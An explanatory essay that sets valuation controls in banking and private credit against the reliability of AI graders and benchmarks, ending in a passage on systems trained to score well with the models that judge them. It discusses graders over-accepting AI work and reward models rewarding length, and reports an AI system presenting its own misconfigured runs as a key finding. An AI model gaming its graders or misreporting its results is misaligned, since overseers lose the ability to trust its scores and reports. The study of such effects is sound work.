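In 2012 JPMorgan had nearly all these controls and still lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio of credit derivatives. The portfolio belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, one of the office's London traders, the "London Whale." A US Senate subcommittee and an internal JPMorgan task force published investigations of the losses in 2013.

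Until January 2012 the traders usually valued the positions near the midpoint between buying and selling prices. As losses grew, the traders chose values closer to the end of that range that made the losses look smaller. By March 16 they had reported losses of $161 million for the year. According to a spreadsheet one trader kept, the loss at midpoint prices was $593 million.

The office's valuation control group did not stop this. It accepted prices within a tolerance around the midpoint, and the SEC later found that the group was understaffed and insufficiently supervised. In May the bank's controller reviewed the end-of-March values and calculated that using midpoint prices would have added $512 million to the losses. The controller still accepted the traders' values as consistent with industry practice, because most fell within the range of dealers' prices.

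JPMorgan, like AIG, found its trading partners harder to ignore. Several disagreed with the bank's valuations when they calculated collateral, and in April the disputes reached $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank also valued some of the same derivatives differently. In May a senior risk officer ordered the Chief Investment Office to value its positions the way the investment bank did, using midpoints from an independent pricing service, and the disputes ended after that.

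The office weakened its VaR control as well. In January its positions helped push the bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million and brought the bank back under the limit. The task force found that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 90 to 110, this gives 10 percent rather than the correct 20, so the model understated how much prices moved.

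JPMorgan's model reviewers had approved the new model after only limited backtesting, partly because the office lacked the records of past positions that a full test required. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The reviewers had the authority to reject the model, but they were under pressure to approve it quickly and did not make sure the office fixed the weaknesses they had found. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised the office's published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

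In July the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, after emails and recorded calls led it to doubt that the traders had valued their positions in good faith. It paid about $920 million to US and British regulators in 2013 and admitted violating US securities laws. US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's former colleagues with hiding losses. They dropped the charges in 2017, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony, so no jury decided whether the valuations were fraudulent.

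## Did disclosure and audit make reported values more reliable?

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show that a bank can have nearly every control and still misvalue a portfolio. But one case cannot show whether the safeguards usually work, so accounting researchers have studied many firms. They had no similar group of companies without SFAS 157's disclosures to use as a comparison, because almost every US company adopted the standard within about a year, during a financial crisis. Instead, they have compared assets in different levels, or firms with stronger and weaker controls.

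Researchers also need a standard for judging reported values. Sale prices would be best, but Level 3 assets seldom sell, so many studies use share prices.

### How much investors paid for Level 3 assets

Song, Thomas and Yi (2010), in *Value Relevance of FAS No. 157 Fair Value Hierarchy Information and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, used US banks' quarterly reports from 2008. Their method estimates how much each dollar of reported assets adds to a bank's share price. In simplified form:

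$$P = a + b_1L_1 + b_2L_2 + b_3L_3 + \dots$$

P is the share price, and each L is the per-share value of the bank's assets in that level. The remaining terms cover its other assets and its debts. If investors accept the reported values, each b should be close to 1. If $b_3$ is 0.75, $10 of Level 3 assets per share adds only $7.50 to the share price.

Song and colleagues found that investors gave Level 3 values less weight than Level 1 or Level 2 values, consistent with the 20 to 30 percent discount that Laux and Leuz reported from similar studies. Investors gave fair values more weight, especially Level 3 values, when a company had strong governance, such as an independent board and no known control weaknesses.

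Riedl and Serafeim (2011), in *Information Risk and Fair Values*, studied the cost of capital, the return investors demand for holding a company's shares. They used beta, which measures how strongly a share price moves with the whole market. A company's beta is a weighted average of the betas of its assets and debts, so they could estimate a separate beta for the assets at each level. Among US financial institutions, Level 3 assets had the highest beta. The difference between Level 3 and the other levels was larger at firms that few analysts followed or whose earnings were hard for analysts to forecast.

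Some firms tried to reassure investors by describing how they checked their fair values, although SFAS 157 did not require it. *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates*, published in the Review of Accounting Studies, compares firms that did this with similar firms that did not. In the matched sample, a dollar of Level 3 assets added about 19 cents more to the share price at firms with these disclosures than at the others. The difference was about 10 cents for Level 1 and about 9 cents for Level 2.

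The Level 1 figure is a reason for caution. A quoted price does not become more accurate when a firm describes its controls, so the firms with the disclosures probably differed in other ways too. The study also found lower information risk for Level 3 assets at these firms, but according to its notes, that result should not be relied on in the matched sample. Investors responded most to disclosures about prices from outside the firm and about checks that assets were in the correct level.

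All these results concern what investors believed. Investors may trust a well-governed bank more even if its values are no more accurate than other banks' values.

### Late write-downs and high estimates

Vyas (2011) looked for bias in the values themselves. *The Timeliness of Accounting Write-Downs by U.S. Financial Institutions During the Financial Crisis of 2007–2008* compared the timing of write-downs with falls in credit indices such as the ABX. Institutions wrote down assets later than the indices implied. Those with stricter governance, or under pressure from regulators or litigants, did so sooner, while those with little capital to spare did so later.

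Part of the delay may have been justified, because the Bank of England thought the ABX exaggerated losses in early 2008. But this is a weaker explanation for the difference between institutions, since they all had access to the same indices.

*Bank Valuation and Accounting Discretion During a Financial Crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012) found that US banks' balance sheets overstated the value of real estate assets compared with their market value, especially during the US mortgage crisis. Banks with many mortgage-backed securities also set aside less money for bad loans. Distressed banks chose accounting categories that let them report higher values. Since banks carried many of these assets at cost, the findings are stronger evidence about managers' incentives than about fair value models.

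A more direct test compares the values that different firms report for the same asset. Insurers often hold the same bond, and US regulators collect the value each insurer gives it. *Strategic Estimation of Asset Fair Values* (Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova, 2018) used these values and found that insurers tended to report higher ones when they made their own estimates. The comparison doesn't require a market price, and it can separate a high estimate from a risky asset, which a study of share prices cannot easily do.

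### When a firm's own estimate is better

Two studies suggest the opposite. *The Financial Reporting of Fair Value Based on Managerial Inputs versus Market Inputs* (Altamuro and Zhang, 2013) examined mortgage servicing rights. The owner collects borrowers' payments for the lender and keeps a fee, so the right's value depends on how long the borrowers keep paying. These rights seldom trade. Some banks valued them with Level 2 inputs and others with Level 3 inputs, and the Level 3 values better reflected the cash flows and risks of the underlying mortgages.

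This is likely because a bank knows its own borrowers. If the only observable input comes from a different group of mortgages, an estimate from the bank's own records may be more accurate.

*Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan, 2016) questions the share-price studies more broadly. A bank carries most of its loans at cost. If the banks with many Level 3 assets in 2008 also had the worst loans, investors would have marked down their shares because of the loans, and researchers using the equation above could wrongly attribute the discount to Level 3. Closed-end funds (investment funds with listed shares) avoid most of this problem because they report nearly all their assets at fair value. In these funds, Level 3 values were about as closely related to share prices as Level 1 and Level 2 values.

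The two sets of findings are compatible if managers know more about their assets than outsiders do but sometimes have reasons to overstate their value. An unobservable input can then make a reported value more accurate at one firm and less accurate at another, and an investor cannot distinguish the two firms by the Level 3 label alone.

### Appraisals and sale prices

Commercial property provides the best test against realized outcomes, because buildings eventually sell. *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates* summarizes a study of British companies by Dietrich, Harris and Muller (2001). The study found that outside appraisers' values were much less biased than directors' values and closer to later sale prices. Values were also more reliable when one of the six largest audit firms did the audit.

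This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that outside checks work, but the companies chose their own appraisers and auditors, and a company with honest directors may be more willing to hire strict ones. Appraisers of office buildings can also learn from sales of similar buildings, while valuers of private loans usually lack comparable sales.

### Private credit in 2026

Private credit tests the rules that have applied since 2011. Its loans rarely trade, and their values affect investors more directly than the values of a bank's loans do. Many funds sell new shares and buy back existing ones at a price based on their own estimates. If those estimates are too high, new investors pay too much and departing investors are overpaid at the expense of those who stay.

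In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Apollo, KKR See Record-Wide Gap on Valuing Stressed Private Loan* (2025) reported that an Apollo fund valued a loan to the software company Medallia at 77 cents on the dollar, while a fund co-managed by KKR and Future Standard valued the same loan at 91. Suppose a fund without debt holds only loans like this one, values them at 91 and pays $1,000,000 to an investor who leaves. If 77 is the right value, that investor's share was worth about $846,000, and the remaining investors have lost about $154,000.

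At least one of the two values was probably far from what a buyer would have paid, but the gap does not show which. Large differences were still rare at the time, according to Bloomberg Law.

The Medallia gap became public because business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend mostly to private companies, must publish the value of each loan they hold. Octus' *One in five BDC loans marked below 90 falls into nonaccrual* uses these figures for all 174 BDCs. A fund puts a loan on nonaccrual, meaning it stops counting the interest as income, when it doubts the borrower will pay. In the first quarter of 2026, the BDCs reported 2.01 percent of their debt investments, measured at cost, on nonaccrual. The rate rose to 3.24 percent when Octus counted every BDC's loans to the borrowers behind those nonaccrual loans.

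The higher rate may overstate the problem, because a borrower can stop paying its junior lenders while still paying the senior ones. Octus also sells this analysis. But the difference of about $6 billion shows how much a fund's reported troubles can depend on its own judgment.

The same data partly support the funds' values. Of the loans priced between 90 and 95, 13.8 percent went on nonaccrual within 15 months, compared with 20.2 percent of those priced below 90, as expected if lower values reflect higher risk. This does not test whether the values were at the right level, since a fund could overvalue every loan by 10 points and still rank them correctly.

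### Claims of inflated values

BlackRock TCP Capital, a listed BDC, became the most prominent case. In January 2026 it warned of a sharp fall in net asset value (assets minus debts). The final figure was $7.07 per share, down 19 percent from $8.71 three months earlier. Its shares fell 13 percent in a day, and investors filed class actions claiming that it had misvalued its loans. *BlackRock private credit fund’s valuations are probed by DOJ* (Fishlow and Benny-Morrison, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had sought information about the fund's valuations and questioned executives. BlackRock declined to comment. The fund cut its value by another 5 percent in May, according to Capital Brief's *BlackRock TCP boss to depart amid private credit valuation probe*.

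A fall of 19 percent in one quarter could mean that the fund had delayed recognizing losses, or that several borrowers got into trouble at once. Investigators can distinguish the two by looking at what the fund knew about each borrower at the earlier date.

The prosecutors are looking beyond one fund. In June 2026 Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said his office was looking at possible valuation discrepancies in private credit (Bloomberg Law, *Private Credit Marks Drawing More Scrutiny From SDNY Prosecutors*, 2026). He said that different prices for assets on different balance sheets were central to several recent corporate collapses, including First Brands'.

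In another case, two shareholders sued the adviser of Blue Owl Technology Finance, a BDC that lends mostly to software companies, alleging that it inflated asset values to collect higher fees. Romero (2026), in *Investors sue Blue Owl advisor, allege inflated marks drove windfall fees*, reports that fees rose 191 percent, from $95 million in 2021 to $276 million in 2025, while assets grew 134 percent. The shareholders also object to fees on payment-in-kind interest, which a borrower adds to its debt instead of paying in cash. The court has not ruled on these claims, and rising fees alone do not prove that the values were too high.

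The plaintiffs also criticize the fund's five independent directors, who all sat on the boards of five other Blue Owl BDCs. The complaint alleges that each earned more than $1 million from these boards in 2025. Under an SEC rule, a fund's board can delegate valuation to the adviser but must oversee it. If the allegation is right, the directors had a financial reason not to challenge the adviser's valuations.

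### The managers' side

Blue Owl has evidence from a large sale, which AIG never had. It sold $1.4 billion of loans from three of its funds at 99.7 percent of face value, according to InvestmentNews' *Warning! Private credit has a valuation problem*. The sale counts against the claim that private loans in general are worth much less than their reported values, but it doesn't test the values of the loans Blue Owl kept. A full test would compare each loan's price with the fund's last estimate of its value, not with its face value.

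*Does Private Credit and the BDC Sector Have a Valuation Problem*, an opinion piece in the trade newsletter BDC Credit Reporter, also defends managers. It calls the debate mostly one-sided and objects to treating differences in how managers value the same loan as a sign of cheating. Two careful lenders can indeed disagree about a borrower in difficulty, so a difference on one loan is not enough to tell whether a manager's values are usually on the high side.

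Investors have become more doubtful. *Sharp discounts for private credit funds* (Kelly, 2026) reports that an index of listed BDC shares fell 21.4 percent over the year to August 3, 2026. The asset manager PIMCO argues in *The Credit Market Lens* that BDCs still carried their existing loans at elevated values while market prices had moved away from those values. But share prices also reflect the funds' debts, their fees and fear of future losses, so the fall alone cannot show how far the loans were overvalued.

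### What SEC staff asked for

On September 28, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, and its head of investment management, Brian Daly, issued a staff statement on valuing private assets. Like the SEC's letters of March 2008, it created no new obligations. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) lists its main points. Funds should use the credit spreads and returns that buyers currently demand. They should also get detailed, timely information about borrowers and regularly compare their models' results with market evidence, such as sales of similar loans.

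Hunter (2026) explains in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* that SEC staff also warned funds against boilerplate disclosure and drew attention to payment-in-kind interest. Firms had been required to disclose Level 3 inputs for about 15 years by then, so the warning suggests that a firm can meet the requirement without telling investors much about its own assets.

The SEC urged auditors to stay skeptical of managers' judgments and to reconsider old assumptions when markets are under stress, according to a Chinese-language report, 东方财富网's *私募信贷赎回压力加剧 美SEC发文敦促机构严查资产估值* (2026).

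Many funds do not review their assumptions often. *Private market valuation practices under pressure as AI use surges* (Randall, 2026) reports the private credit results of Deloitte's summer 2026 survey of 95 fund groups. While 48 percent updated values daily for observable inputs such as interest rates, only 4 percent also reviewed unobservable inputs, expected cash flows and methods daily. The largest group, 39 percent, did this full review quarterly. A value that changes daily can therefore depend on a default rate that nobody has reviewed for weeks.

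An SEC case from February 2026 shows that regulators can act over loan pricing even when the loans turn out well. The SEC found that Madison Capital, an adviser, had been negligent in pricing loans it sold to affiliated private funds between March and May 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets. McDermott's *SEC action acts as valuation processes reminder for credit funds* notes that all but one of the loans performed fully or were repaid. Madison Capital paid a $900,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and had already reimbursed the funds about $5.2 million including interest.

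The repayments did not show whether the price was fair. Buyers in a crisis demand a higher return, so they pay less for the same future repayments, and the funds could have paid too much even for loans that borrowers later repaid in full.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence favors some safeguards more than others.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
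| Outside appraisal | Closer to later sale prices for British property | Private loans offer fewer sales to learn from |
| Comparing holders of the same asset | Revealed insurers' high estimates and the Medallia gap | Does not show which holder is right |
| Strong governance | More weight on Level 3 values, earlier write-downs | Well-run firms may differ in other ways |
| Large audit firm | More reliable British property values | Companies choose their auditors |
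| Sorting values into levels | Investors in banks priced the levels differently | Level 3 values are sometimes the better ones |

Outside appraisal has the strongest evidence because researchers tested it against sales. It may improve reliability less for private credit, even though 69 percent of the fund groups in Deloitte's survey now get prices from an outside provider. If a loan has never traded, the provider must also use a model to price it.

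None of these studies isolates the effect of the Level 3 reconciliation, the published ranges of inputs or the sensitivity figures that IFRS 13 requires. Firms had to adopt many disclosures together, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to one of them. The studies of auditors' behavior explain how an audit can miss a bad estimate, but they do not measure how much worse the values would be without an audit.

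Neither US nor international rules require a firm to publish its last estimate of each asset's value beside the price it later received. Outsiders could assemble much of this record for BDCs, since these funds publish a value for every loan each quarter and many of the loans are eventually repaid, restructured or sold.

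## How far do AI graders' scores stand from realized outcomes?

Outsiders can compare a lending fund's past valuations with what its loans later repaid. A few research groups have made a similar comparison for AI by collecting work that had an automated score and asking qualified people whether they would accept it. Most of this work never went to a paying client, so the human verdicts only approximate realized outcomes, but the scores can still be tested against them.

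### Who gives the verdict in 2026

Developers depend most on AI graders for work without an answer key, such as the long research reports in the LongCat comparisons. AI graders also mark questions with known answers, which is easier. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes an "equality checker", a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer. A simple program would reject "one half" if the reference were "0.5", but the language model can recognize that they match without having to solve the problem.

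For several prominent results on paid work and programming, the verdict comes from people or fixed tests.

| Result | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People who compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Epoch AI's tests on its own work | People who apply the standard for Epoch's employees |
| GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks | Experts, with an AI grader as a cheaper substitute |
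| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of programming tasks | Unit tests |
| Humanity's Last Exam, as Artificial Analysis runs it | An AI grader that has the reference answer |
| Most benchmarks for long research reports | An AI grader with a rubric |

### A grader tuned on weaker systems

Judging work on the Remote Labor Index takes people a lot of effort because its projects are large. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and cover 23 fields. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project.

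The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader, an agent that opens and inspects both the AI's deliverable and the professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers calibrated it on four earlier systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max). People had accepted 3.3 percent of those systems' work, so the developers set a single cutoff that would make the grader accept about the same share. They then used the grader on two newer systems they had not used for calibration.

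| System | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI grader | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

At these rates, people accepted GPT-5.5's deliverables on 15 of 240 projects and the grader accepted them on 43, so at least 28 of the grader's acceptances were wrong by the human standard.

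A short calculation shows how much the grader's behavior changed. Let h be the share of work that people accept, t the share of that good work the grader also accepts, and f the share of rejected work that it wrongly accepts. The grader's overall acceptance rate is

$$a = t\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Since t cannot be more than 1, f must be at least (a − h)/(1 − h), which is 12 percent for GPT-5.5 and 11 percent for Opus 4.8. For the earlier systems, f was at most about 3 percent, because the grader accepted only about 3 percent of all their work. The grader was thus more than three times as likely to pass bad work from the newer systems.

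The developers fitted one cutoff to systems whose work people nearly always rejected, which gave them little evidence about how the grader would treat work that was almost good enough. The bank that calibrated its loan model to a purchase price of $900,000 had a similar problem, because two versions of the model fitted that price but gave different values once conditions changed. The grader's overestimate stayed roughly as large across the range of reasonable cutoffs, so the choice of cutoff was not the main problem.

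### Why the grader accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the grader's lack of skill with professional software. To judge a 3D model or an animation, a grader must open the files in such software and use it competently. AI agents are still weak at this, so the grader has the same limitations as the systems it grades.

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the 3D model would see these defects, but a grader that looks only at the picture would miss them and might accept the work.

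The way the developers ran the newer systems may also have contributed. They added a second AI agent that reviewed each deliverable like a demanding client, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the work, but it may also have removed the faults an AI reviewer can detect, leaving faults that would be harder for an AI grader to find. The Center did not report a test that separates this effect from the lack of skill.

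People are still the official judges, and they accepted 15.8 percent of the work of Claude Fable 5, the best system in the July 2026 results. The first published figure, 16.1 percent, covered only the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the work, 新智元 reported. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new systems, because it costs more per unit of text.

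In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index's rules require people to judge every deliverable, and Scale Labs runs those evaluations, so these should be human verdicts too. If an AI grader with the July bias had produced the 41.3 percent, the human figure would be between 14 and 18 percent, about the same as Fable 5's. Readers therefore need to know who judged the work to tell whether Fable 5.2 is a large advance over Fable 5 or no advance.

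### Questions a grader cannot answer

A grader can also fail because it lacks knowledge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked finance professionals to write 160 difficult questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six language models as right or wrong, and five of the models then graded the same answers.

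In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December 31 is $7,875, even though the company has paid only $3,000 by then. A grader that treats the payment as the expense will mark $3,000 as right and $7,875 as wrong. Running the grader again may not help, because it can make the same mistake each time. The study took a majority vote over five runs of each grader, and the problem remained.

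The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer as the reference, kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer. If chance agreement were 50 percent, observed agreement would have fallen from 93 to 58 percent.

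Giving the grader an expert's reference answer largely fixed this. With a reference, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o without one. But the reference has to be correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that the older benchmark used as references for its 40 questions and found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

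These graders belong to GPT-4o's generation, and current models can answer many more questions. But developers want to grade the hardest work of their newest systems, and there may be no grader much more capable than the system it grades. Expert references are also less practical for a research report than for a lease calculation, because the expert would have to do most of the research and another good report might reach its conclusions by a different route.

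### What agreement with experts measures

OpenAI tested an AI grader against human experts for GDPval. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that the grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. The gap is only 5 points, but both figures include the experts' own errors.

If every comparison has one right answer and graders make their mistakes independently, two experts who are each right with probability q will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Experts who agree 71 percent of the time would then each be right about 82 percent of the time. An AI grader that agrees with such an expert 66 percent of the time would be right about 75 percent of the time. The 5-point gap in agreement would therefore correspond to a gap of about 8 points in accuracy. Real graders share some of their mistakes, so this is only an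 illustration.

Agreement was highest on the work of less capable models, which is easier to tell apart from human work. The GPT-5-based grader also did worse on capable OpenAI models, which suggests that graders may favor models from their own family. The Center for AI Safety quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the grader is "not a full substitute for industry expert graders."

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a grader tends to accept bad work or reject good work. For example, two AI graders might each check 100 deliverables, of which experts would accept 30.

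| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Good work wrongly rejected | 10 | 0 |
| Bad work wrongly accepted | 10 | 20 |
| Agreement with experts | 80% | 80% |
| Reported acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |

Grader A's mistakes cancel out, so its acceptance rate is exactly right. Grader B agrees with the experts just as often but reports an acceptance rate 20 points too high. If a developer publishes only the agreement rate, readers can't tell which kind of grader it used.

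Results also depend on the task. The research institute RAND tested five language models as graders on several sets of material, including student essays and biology questions. Its best method, which gave the grader a single rubric, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases the models were at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, but this is weak evidence of how well they grade work that only a specialist can judge.

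*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) used two AI graders, one of which came closer to human standards than the other. GPT-5 scored the images, sales job application messages and humorous acronyms that people had made with an AI system. Across these tasks, its scores correlated with human ratings about as well as the human ratings correlated with each other. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified users' messages as collaborative or directive. Its agreement with people was only fair, while people agreed with each other moderately well. The graders were different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference, but checking one task clearly would not have shown how well the graders did on both.

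The same study gives a reason not to treat users' opinions as the outcome. The researchers told some of the 162 participants that their model was better than it really was, and told others that it was worse. Before using the model, the first group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second group rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. GPT-5's scores for the finished work rose with the model's actual capability and did not depend on what the researchers had told the participants, so the AI grader was a better guide to capability than the users' impressions.

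### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared automated scores with a more demanding human standard, whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. The scores came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI system must fix a problem in a real software project and unit tests, rather than a learned model, grade the fix. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

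The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent. Some refusals may reflect differences in taste, and the developers had been able to revise their work after feedback. METR treated 68 percent as the merge rate for fully acceptable patches and divided the AI systems' merge rates by it. If 60 percent of a system's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 30 percent, the adjusted merge rate is 30/68, or 44 percent, which reduces the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate from 30 points to 16.

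After this adjustment, the test scores were on average 24 points higher than the merge rates, compared with 35 points without it. The adjusted figure is fairer if the refusals of human patches were mostly noise. Even by the adjusted standard, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

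The gap between test scores and merge rates was clear in all three projects, but the evidence on how it changes over time is weak. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates improved faster than test scores.

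The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current systems. Each system had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The study also doesn't show how an AI grader would have scored the same patches. A model that reads the code could notice bad style, which unit tests ignore, but it could also accept a plausible patch that a test would have rejected.

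Unit tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that OpenAI had recommended. An automated process with a researcher's final check found 200 broken tasks, and a team of software engineers found 249. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so correct work failed. Others checked too little, so incomplete work passed. OpenAI estimates that 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate is right, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks. A system can still solve a broken task properly, but a pass there is weak evidence that it did.

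### Two-thirds of the way to an acceptable report

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on work it would otherwise pay its own staff to do, so its judgment of the results is close to a real client's. In the October 2026 test, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

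Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the rubric items. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report with this mistake could satisfy many rubric items about structure, clarity and method even though its main conclusion was wrong.

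Average rubric scores and acceptance rates can differ widely even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a report is usable only if it meets all 24 criteria, and it has an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each one. Its expected score is 90 percent, but its chance of meeting them all is only 8 percent. Real criteria tend to be met or missed together, which makes meeting them all more likely than in this example. Still, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar pattern on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 office tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score of any model tested but met every criterion on just 3 percent of tasks.

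Epoch's result also depends on which tasks it includes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is a favorable realized outcome. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes the remaining set a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do overall.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models and graded the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

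### Errors of level and errors of ranking

A grader's scores can be wrong in level, meaning too high or too low, or in ranking, meaning that a worse system scores above a better one. A grader can make level errors without ranking errors, just as a lending fund could overvalue all its loans by 10 points and still rank them correctly.

The AI grader for the Remote Labor Index mostly made errors of level. Its ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. For n systems without ties, this measure is

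$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. With five systems, swapping one neighboring pair gives exactly 0.90. That is a good result, but a ranking of a few systems is easy to get nearly right when some are much better than others.

The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated grader is useful for tracking relative progress. The grader ranked the systems well, but it overstated how fast they improved. The acceptance rate among human evaluators rose about 2.5-fold, from 3.3 percent for the earlier systems to 8.33 percent for Opus 4.8, while the AI grader's acceptance rate rose about sixfold. An investor who used the grader's scores to forecast when AI could do most freelance work would expect it much too soon.

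A grader's scoring errors also distort comparisons between systems when the errors differ from one system to another. People preferred Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 by about 2 points, but the grader overestimated GPT-5.5 slightly more than Opus 4.8, which shrank the gap to less than 1 point. One more point of bias in GPT-5.5's favor would have reversed the order. Unit tests have a similar weakness. In METR's sample, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed the tests, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality.

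A customer choosing between a strong system and a weak one can therefore put some trust in a biased grader. If the two systems are close, the customer needs to know that the bias is about the same for both. A company deciding whether to let an AI system deliver work without review needs the scores to be accurate in absolute terms, because even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether a system is good enough.

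## What happens when a system is built to score well with the model that judges it?

An AI system, unlike a loan, can change in response to its scores. Its developer may even have trained it on the score customers later see, or on a similar grader's. In discussing where reward models and published metrics should be kept separate, Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

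### Picking the best of many

The simplest version of this problem involves no training. A developer who builds several versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score tends to keep one whose score was lucky. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example by Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) note in a correction to their original paper that the overstatement shrinks when the options differ in value.

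Banks face this effect too. If a bank buys the loans that its model values furthest above the asking price, it will end up with too many overvalued loans, even if the model is right on average about all the loans on offer.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in AI systems that revise themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions. A program then tested them on the same small set of questions and kept the best version if it beat the current one. The tasks, such as solving school mathematics problems and sorting bank customers' queries, have known answers, so a biased grader cannot explain the results.

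In a study whose design Hu and Tang fixed in advance, the final score on the 16 questions used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

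### How training goes past the peak

Luck of this kind makes a score too high, but it does not normally make the work worse. Training against a reward model can do both:

1. The reward model picks up features that go with good responses in its sample of preference judgments. If the longer answers were usually better, it gives higher scores to long answers.
2. Training then favors high-scoring responses, whether they score well because they are better or only because they are longer.
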